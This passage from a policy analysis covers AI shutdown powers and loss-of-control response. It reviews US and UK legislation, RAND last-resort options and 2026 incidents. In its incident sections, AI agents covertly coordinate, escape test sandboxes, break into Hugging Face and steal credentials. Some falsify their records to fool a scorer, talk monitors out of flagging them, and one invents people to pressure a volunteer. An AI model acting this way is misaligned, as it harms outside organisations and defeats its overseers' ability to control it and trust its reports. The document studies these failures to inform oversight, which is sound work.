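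The directive began with a report by researchers at a partner company. Another risk is that other companies will become less willing to look for flaws or tell officials about them if a finding can take a product off the market within days. Liability creates the same problem for incident reporting, and the effect would be stronger if companies thought that officials punished them selectively.

### Bills that would create the power

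The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the government much of the power that Commerce had to improvise. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large developers to keep a working way to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order a company to use it.

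The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill from 2025, would instead set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers that refused to take part could not deploy their models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would be little use once something had gone wrong with a model that had already been released, or with one that never leaves the company.

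| | Commerce directive, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, through CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Energy secretary |
| On what trigger? | Risk of military intelligence use; no evidence given | An incident outside testing: sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | A developer's plan to deploy an advanced system |
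| What can the official require? | A licence before any foreign national gets access | Proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown | Participation in government testing |
| By what deadline? | Immediately | "As soon as practicable" after an order | Testing programme to start within 90 days of enactment |
| Penalty | Criminal and civil | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $1 million a day |
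| Progress | Withdrawn after 18 days | In committee in late August 2026 | In committee in June 2026 |

The Kill Switch Act is the only one of the three with loss of control as a trigger. It also has the safeguards that the June directive lacked. The secretary would have to report each order and the reasoning behind it to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would count as refused if it got no answer within five days. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, which is sensible if the danger is real.

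The definitions need more work. "Loss of control" covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Like the definition in S. 2938, this is broad enough to include many minor cases. The requirement that orders be proportionate is the main protection against a shutdown over a trivial one.

The exclusion for testing creates the opposite problem, because the OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Officials could argue that the exclusion no longer applies when a test reaches another company's servers, since the bill says that red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) takes place in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the exclusion still applies. Amending the bill to cover any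 test once it affects outside systems would fix this.

Timing is another weakness. The secretary can give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so an alarming test result or a sudden jump in research speed would not be enough. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the secretary might not know about an emergency for two weeks. The bill also does not mention training. Halting a training run might count as "proportionate" action, but a company could dispute that.

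An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a switch won't be a simple fix for unpredictable agents. The warning is fair, because a model might interfere with its own shutdown mechanism, and hospitals or power companies might depend on the model that officials want to turn off. The bill handles the second problem better than the first. It tells the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and suggests milder steps such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. The required switch would still be useful against a model that had not yet learned to get around it.

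Other proposals would regulate frontier AI more generally. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that would require the largest developers to publish safety information and submit to independent verification, and would suspend state frontier AI safety laws for three years (Spencer Fane, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, 2026). In July Obernolte put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose full title refers to oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for another directive like the one in June, but only against foreign users.

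When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

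## What could be done once a system was out of its developer's hands?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 without having to find it first, because the model ran on servers the company controlled. Once Anthropic stopped processing prompts, nobody outside the company could use the model.

Even a hosted model cannot be shut down with a single switch. Strong AI systems run across many computers at once, so companies are building layers of controls, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). At OpenAI, a monitoring system now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, either for one request or for a whole company's account.

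These controls work because the agent depends on something its operator owns. That was probably also true of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had known what they were doing, it could have stopped them by ending the tests, but that would not have recovered any stolen passwords or removed any programs the agents had left behind.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. A copy on someone else's machine would therefore keep running even if the developer deleted the original. To shut the model down, somebody would have to find that machine, persuade or compel its owner to turn it off, and do the same for every other copy before the remaining ones made more. The owners might live in different countries and not know what their machines were running.

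The largest models are a little easier to find because they need expensive AI chips that most computers lack, and companies that rent out chips keep billing records. Smaller models can run on more computers. If the developer published the weights, thousands of people may already have the file legally.

In 2024, CNAS proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorisation, so a government could disable them without having to search for them. According to Axios, CNAS says that today's versions of the technology would need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Chips already sold without the mechanism would keep working. The licensing system would also attract attackers, since whoever took it over could switch off everyone else's chips.

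### RAND's three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he worked out what three of them would require. He chose options that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed the worst kind of emergency, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe for humanity and the survival of the US government.

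The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer finds that the plan makes sense only under four conditions.

1. The pulse would have to disable the computers the AI runs on. Buildings block much of it, and nobody can find out how much damage would result without trying.
2. The United States would need enough weapons. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations.
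3. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. It could wreck the power grids people need to survive, while an AI with shielded machines or backups might recover.
4. Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire, although the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. The plan would also be useful in very few situations, because officials who knew where the AI was running could cut the power there. Without that knowledge, they would have to black out much of the world and hope that this stopped the AI.

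Shutting down the internet would be difficult because engineers designed it to survive the loss of its parts. The US government would have to control many organisations at once, including a lot of foreign ones, and a capable AI might find other routes for its traffic. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time to help. A partial or temporary shutdown is more realistic, but it would disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and military systems, and would only slow the AI's spread. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

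The last option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because defenders could give theirs whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its resources. But they are still speculative, and a hunter/killer AI with enough autonomy to succeed might itself escape control, leaving the government with two rogue AIs.

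Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention matters most. He also concludes that governments should coordinate before a crisis, because prior agreements would allow quick local and national responses that do less damage. He calls the analysis preliminary. His assessment of the tools applies only to the extreme case he assumed, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Such measures might be enough against a model that had only just copied itself to a few rented servers.

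### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher tries to cover the range between those two cases. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's RAND paper and builds on it, so his work is not an independent check on hers or his. He plans a response only for cases where recovery would be extremely costly but still possible, and divides those cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In accidental loss of control, no AI system is trying to escape, but people can no longer intervene because AI systems interact too fast or society depends too heavily on them.

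For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically at a preset threshold and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation. Officials would take increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher level, and keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

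He sorts both kinds of incident into three classes, according to how much disruption the response would justify.

| Class | Disruption | If the AI is acting deliberately | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed test environments, human approval at checkpoints |
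| 1 | Significant restrictions on networks, data centres or robots | Shutting down parts of the network, denying the AI computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting the links between their infrastructure |

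Class 0, the bottom of the scale, matches recent experience well. In May 2026 Gruetzemacher gave the example of an agent in a data centre that attacks outside systems through unknown software flaws. The developer terminates it and moves later tests somewhere more secure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The rule for moving up a class is less convincing. He suggests that officials should take Class 1 or Class 2 measures once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures would cause. This keeps the response proportionate, but it counts only damage already done. If a model had copied itself to 50 servers without harming anyone, the rule would not yet justify these measures, even though acting then might do the least damage. Officials should instead compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the harm they expect if they wait. The expected harm is much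 harder to estimate, and he offers no method for it.

### Could anyone tell the categories apart?

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell whether an incident is deliberate or accidental. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard that could be. The agents cooperated covertly, which suggests an adversary, but he gives unplanned coordination between agents as an example of an accident. The agents may have been pursuing the goal of their test too zealously, with no aim of escaping from OpenAI, and nobody could have established on the first night whether that was so.

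According to Smith and colleagues, the government would also have limited access to information about the AI's behaviour and would need the owners or operators of the affected networks to provide it. Those owners might have lost control of their own logs.

If officials mistake an adversary for an accident, they may restore the system quickly and let it resume, whereas the opposite mistake keeps machines off for longer than necessary. At Class 0 that delay does little harm, because one data centre stays off for a few extra days. Officials could therefore assume that every small incident is deliberate until someone shows otherwise. At Class 2 the same assumption could kill people, since hospitals, water and food distribution would all be without power.

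Gruetzemacher wants extremely high-confidence verification before any Class 2 measure, but he concedes that it may not be available quickly. He also suggests that infrastructure may need protocols for shutting it down by default if nobody can reach the people in charge of it. Such a protocol could be more dangerous than most of the incidents it is meant for, because a storm or an ordinary telephone failure could trigger it and black out a country.

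Officials could tell only in hindsight whether recovery was extremely costly or impossible. The distinction is useful for deciding what to build beforehand, but in a crisis they would have to act as if recovery were possible.

### Limiting the damage in advance

These problems are a good argument for measures that work whatever the cause. Gruetzemacher proposes some that would keep recovery possible, such as the hand-operated shutdown switches for power plants, or robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Drawing on earlier RAND work, he argues that people don't have to outwit a superintelligent system if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around.

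*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about a RAND paper on such defences, also points out that a defence able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would work no matter who had built or released the AI, including a hostile state, a criminal or a company that published its weights. A careful developer's internal controls cover only its own systems. But a defence could still fail if the AI persuaded someone with access to let it through, and Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain a danger.

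His other kind of measure would make a shutdown bearable. A minister who knows the country could still distribute food and medicine is more likely to order a shutdown in time. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. He also hopes that good preparations would deter an AI from trying to take over. This is much more speculative, because the AI would have to know about the preparations and be cautious in judging its chances.

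Jackson gives similar advice but bases it on more ordinary accidents, which he expects AI agents to make common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Jackson cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which crashed Windows computers that staff then had to repair by hand. The crashes cost US firms more than $5 billion. AI didn't cause them, but an agent's mistake could spread through the same connections.

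Jackson recommends that companies limit how fast their agents can act and what those agents can reach. Infrastructure operators should invest in cybersecurity and keep older or manual ways of running their systems. Emergency managers should have communications that still work if AI fails, and should check whether they have the authority to cut power to a data centre that is not on fire. Data centre operators should learn to isolate one customer's system, because a single system is hard to pick out and the alternative may be to disconnect everyone. Jackson also refers to a companion RAND report, written with Vermeer, on switches that would let a company cut itself off from the internet.

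Manual fallback has worked before. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. They could do that because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. A utility that hands its control room to AI and dismisses its field crews has no manual fallback, even if its emergency plan includes one. Jackson acknowledges that fallbacks cost money to maintain, and that some of AI's most valuable uses depend on the speed and tight connections that make accidents worse.

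Jackson argues that the expense can give a country a competitive advantage. In his hypothetical example, one country gets advanced AI first, but another that gets it later eventually pulls ahead because it loses 5 percent less to AI accidents. The advantage is large when accidents cost nearly as much as AI earns. If AI earns a country $100 billion a year and accidents cost it $95 billion, cutting that cost by 5 percent nearly doubles the net gain, from $5 billion to $9.75 billion. If accidents cost only $5 billion, the same cut adds a quarter of a billion to a net gain of $95 billion. Jackson's economic argument therefore depends on how bad the accidents turn out to be, which nobody knows. He also sets aside the most extreme scenarios, so his proposal is not a plan for responding to an AI takeover.

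Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes.

Jackson argues, more persuasively, that most of his measures do not require officials to know who or what caused the damage. A hospital can switch to paper records without knowing why its computers have failed. Getting companies to pay is difficult, since a careful company can still suffer from another's carelessness. Jackson suggests that businesses act together or that government take the lead. He gives no budget or deadline, and Gruetzemacher is unsure which organisation could manage a programme as large as the one he wants.

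### Which measures are worth having anyway?

Manual controls, offline backups and communications that don't rely on the public internet should come first, because they would be worth the money in a ransomware attack, a storm or a war. Limits on agents and the ability to isolate one data centre customer are also worth having, because companies already face hackers and software errors. Reserves of food and medicine are expensive, and a government should justify them mainly by their use in a pandemic or a war.

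The case for licensed chips is less clear. They could help to enforce export controls, but they would create a single system whose failure could stop AI computing everywhere. A national internet switch looks like a bad investment because governments have repeatedly cut off the internet during protests and attackers would try to take control of the switch. Cutoffs for individual companies would provide much of the protection with far less danger. Hunter/killer AI may deserve research in sealed environments, but deploying it could cause another loss of control. The nuclear option does not justify building anything.

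The coordination that Vermeer recommends may be the cheapest useful step. Before any crisis, a government could agree with other countries on whom to call at any hour to have a server switched off, and what evidence that person would need. Police could use the same arrangement against ordinary cybercriminals.

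## Could a government detect the problem and act in time?

An agreement about whom to call to have a server switched off is useful only if somebody notices the problem early enough. After an AI system's first harmful act, people have to detect the activity, trace it to a particular system and report it to the government. Officials then have to decide what to do and issue an order, and a company has to carry it out. The incidents of 2026 show how long most of these steps took in practice. When people decided to stop an AI system on their own machines, they could usually do most of the work within hours, but noticing that something was wrong took from about two days to seven months.

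### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model for internal use only, could attack software. It ran them as tens of thousands of agents, each in a sealed environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents got impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software.

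In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

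The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left one another messages during training, reached the internet, and used login keys that Hugging Face users had exposed online | Around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
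| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the internal server during a hacking evaluation | An alert on 27 June led OpenAI staff to the message board; they advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the server through heavy use | OpenAI found the takeover on 5 July, took the server offline, closed the gap and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and shared 14 working Hugging Face login keys | No alert recorded |
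| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, collected passwords and copied private source code | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI system; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert sounded at 12:03 UTC; staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 |
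| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, then said so publicly |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI reported the internal model's whole family shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July |

The often-quoted figure of four and a half days covers the whole campaign, including preparations from 9 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for 11 July alone, or one every 11 seconds. Most actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told readers of the company's report that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was a simulation, according to Fortune (2026). A system trying to do damage could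 have done far more in the same time.

The 27 June alarm came two weeks before the break-in. Staff investigated it and found the message board, but no rule required them to stop the evaluation. OpenAI says that even after the server crashed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise that the agents' messages were significant. Better detection would not have helped much here, because OpenAI had the warning and misjudged it.

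Identifying the source of the attack then took another week. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, and neither company realised that OpenAI's models were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face login keys among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers. If the companies had compared records on 17 July, they would probably have made the connection that day.

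Hugging Face also lost time because it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A government could arrange in advance for approved incident responders to use models without those restrictions.

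Cutting off the agents' access protected Hugging Face, but the evaluations continued at OpenAI until 19 July. In the five and a half hours between that day's alert and the first steps to stop them, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. Finding the last version of the model took another ten days, although it was on OpenAI's own machines. An order to find every copy on other people's machines would take much longer to carry out.

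### Incidents that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

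In all three cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. One model broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

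The earliest of these cases dated from April, three months before the review. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

A government that waited for victims to complain would have heard about Hugging Face, which uses AI to sort through its own security data, but not about these cases. Even if it had known about them, it might have misjudged them. On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. Its later assessment found that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. An official choosing a response in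 the first week would have had only the earlier, milder account.

In the third case of the summer, a government body, UK AISI, was running the models itself. It was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking, and had deliberately left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs, two more actions than the Institute for Security and Technology counted in its assessment. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst instance, it invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

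The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They could move that fast because the people who found the problem also had the authority and means to stop it. Officials dealing with a company's model would lack both until the company contacted them, and might still lack them afterward.

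### The time each step took

Here are the three cases by step. Dates for Anthropic cover its four incidents together.

| Step | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | 11 July for the break-in; May for the first use of strangers' login keys | January | 25 July |
| Detection | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | 24 July for three incidents; August for the January one | 28 July |
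| Attribution | 20 July | On detection, from Anthropic's own records | On detection |
| Government learns of it | By 16 July, without a culprit; by 21 July, with one | By 30 July for three incidents, through publication; later for the January one | On detection, since UK AISI is part of the government |
| Decision and order | By the companies | By Anthropic | By UK AISI's staff |
| Effect | 13 July at Hugging Face; 19–29 July at OpenAI | Evaluations stopped on 23 July | Within an hour of the alert |

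Unlike these cases, the Fable 5 directive tests how quickly a government can order a company to act. The commerce secretary sent his letter three days after the model's release, and Anthropic disabled the model within hours. So officials can move quickly when they know whom to order and the company obeys. During the Hugging Face break-in, they had nobody to order. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and The Decoder reports that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what its models had done.

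The political response took longer. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before the attack was public. By 6 August a House homeland security subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The House science committee met the companies in September, and California sued OpenAI in November. The attack was over before any of these steps began, though they may help establish what went wrong and who should pay for it.

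A reporting deadline that started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, could not have helped, because the intrusion had ended a week earlier. If the deadline had started with the alert of 27 June, a report under New York's 72-hour limit, which is not yet in force, would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. The shorter deadline could therefore have helped, but only under a law that treated the agents' takeover of an internal server as an incident.

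### If the system were copying itself

OpenAI launched the July agents, and their number depended on how many tests it ran. They did not spread by copying their model onto new machines. Loss-of-control plans mostly focus on systems that multiply on their own, where each hour of delay could matter more than the last.

The following invented illustration starts with one escaped copy and assumes a constant doubling time, so the total number of copies is 2^(hours elapsed / doubling time in hours). Four and a half days is 108 hours.

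| Doubling time | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | After 4.5 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 | 8 | about 23 | 32,768 |
| 12 hours | 4 | 64 | 512 | about 1.1 billion |
| 6 hours | 16 | 4,096 | 262,144 | more than a quintillion |

Some numbers in the last column are impossible, since the world does not have a quintillion computers. Growth would slow long before that, because each copy needs hardware that somebody has to pay for or break into. If one copy of a frontier model needs a server with eight AI chips, which rents for $20 an hour, running 23 copies would cost about $11,000 a day, and 512 copies about $246,000. The 262,144 copies would need about 2.1 million chips, and the chips' owners would surely notice the use.

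A lack of money and access obstructed agents in 2026. Mythos 5 failed to find funds for a phone number and had to use a free email service instead. Agents that depend on their developer's computers also stop when the developer's test ends. Activity in the Hugging Face attack fell sharply by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified.

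The most direct recent evidence on rogue copies comes from METR's assessment of agents that four leading companies were using internally in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR's central finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. This is good news about early 2026, but it is weak evidence of how long this limit will last, because the models in the Hugging Face attack came later and were better at finding new ways into other people's systems.

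Stolen access could also remove the financial limit. The agents found 14 working login keys for Hugging Face in one public dataset, and later took cloud credentials from the company's own systems. A system trying to spread might use credentials like those to run copies at someone else's expense. The owner would eventually see the bill, but possibly not for weeks.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of how hard they would be to stop. One phone call may be enough to shut down five hundred copies in a single data centre, while stopping three copies in three countries requires three governments to cooperate. Early action is therefore valuable even if the number of copies grows slowly, because the system may still depend on one company or one country.

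### Fast and gradual loss of control

Agents first wrote a file to the internal server on 20 April, almost 12 weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI trained some of the July agents while the earlier message board was in use. The damaging part of the break-in lasted two and a half days. In emergencies that develop like this, a government could have weeks to act if it hears about small boundary violations inside companies, but only hours or days if it waits for harm outside them.

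A more capable system might not give those weeks of warning. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages on a company server, and Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents discussed altering their records, they were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. A system trying to hide from people would presumably have left less evidence. It's hard to know how much less, because researchers can't study cases that nobody detected.

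Gradual loss of control would give officials plenty of time but no clear moment at which to act. METR's assessment explicitly excluded cases where AI undermines human control indirectly, which could make a later takeover easier without directly seizing any power.

Regular checks would work better than alarms. For example, a government could require essential services to run without AI for one day each year and publish the results. A service that failed would discover the problem during a planned test, and results over several years would show whether the country was becoming more or less able to run without AI. The tests would cost much less than a national shutdown, but they would compete for attention with problems that are already harming people or have deadlines.

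### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is like a circuit breaker that can be tied to any observable event, with the action decided in advance. If OpenAI had already decided to stop any evaluation in which agents in separate runs were found communicating, the evaluation would have ended on 27 June.

OpenAI is now writing a similar plan. Its triggers would cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attacks on other organisations' security. The plan would also set out who may pause a system and who may approve its return. Approving the return matters as much as the pause, since OpenAI shut down the compromised server on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. A good trigger would keep a test stopped until somebody independent of the team running it had checked the repair.

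The choice of signal matters too, because a model's own explanations can mislead whoever reads them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI's follow-up study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7 percent of evaluated transcripts.

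Network activity and logins are harder for a model to explain away. Ordinary security tools raised the alerts at OpenAI on 27 June and 19 July, and the one at UK AISI, after detecting unusual traffic or account activity. Triggers should mostly use signals like these, with the model's reasoning as extra evidence. But the logs must be stored where the agents can't reach them. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read secrets that included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

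False alarms would be common because real incidents are so rare. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to the three incidents it found. An alarm that caught all six but also went off in one of every thousand harmless runs would produce about 141 false alarms, so roughly 96 percent of its warnings would be wrong. Staff who saw that many false warnings might start to ignore the alarm.

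A second check can filter many of these out. In Anthropic's larger search, a first pass flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents. That search covered past records and could run slowly, whereas a trigger has to work while the agent is still acting. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. Those results come from replaying known cases, so they are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle unfamiliar ones.

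The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on what the trigger does. Pausing one evaluation wastes some computing time, and staff can run it again. Taking a public model offline, as happened to Fable 5 for 18 days, affects everyone who has built a product or a hospital system on it. A competitor or a hostile state could also be tempted to set off that kind of trigger on purpose.

It therefore makes sense to automate actions that would do little harm if the alarm were false and leave more disruptive ones to people. A company could automatically pause any test in which an agent reached an outside system without permission, and immediately notify a government duty officer. For a model in public use, a rule could give the developer a short time to show that the alarm was false. Otherwise, the dangerous function would switch off by default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its internal agents already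 works this way. Officials would still have to approve a complete shutdown of a widely used model, and nothing should automatically shut down a power grid or a national network, because a false alarm there could kill people.

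## What powers would the UK government have, and what would the proposals add?

The UK has no AI-specific law that a minister could use to shut down a widely used AI model. The closest is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law that lets ministers make almost any rule they need within hours. These powers are in some ways much broader than anything available to a US president, but it is much less clear that an American company would have to obey the rules.

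### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 1 of the Act, which covers local planning, puts organisations into two categories, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). Category 1 responders, such as the police, fire and ambulance services, must assess local risks and plan for emergencies. Category 2 responders, such as utilities and transport operators, must cooperate and share information. AI developers are in neither category. Responders work together in local resilience forums, which have no power to give their members orders. If an AI system cut off the water in Leeds, these organisations would get bottled water to people, and could do so without knowing the cause.

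The Act defines an emergency mainly by its consequences. It covers any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, as well as war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and injuries, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, to communications, to transport or to health services. The definition would therefore cover a threat of such serious damage from an AI system, even if nobody had told the system to cause harm.

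Part 2 lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, if four conditions hold.

1. An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. For Part 2, it must threaten serious damage across the UK, in one of its nations or in an English region, so trouble at a single hospital would not be enough.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some effect of the emergency.
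3. The need is urgent.
4. Existing law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough.

The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them without the monarch if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property without compensation. But they must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and they cannot ban strikes or impose prison sentences longer than three months. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones.

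No government used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 in its first two decades. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament, partly on the grounds that they had time to pass one. A loss of control that developed over a weekend would fit Part 2 better than the pandemic did, because there would be less time to legislate.

The first condition would be the hardest to meet. The Act covers situations that "may cause" damage, which gives ministers a lot of discretion. But if a model had copied itself to a few rented servers and harmed nobody, government lawyers would want evidence that serious damage to at least a whole region was a real prospect. UK AISI could help provide that evidence if the developer had told it about the incident.

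### Who would take charge?

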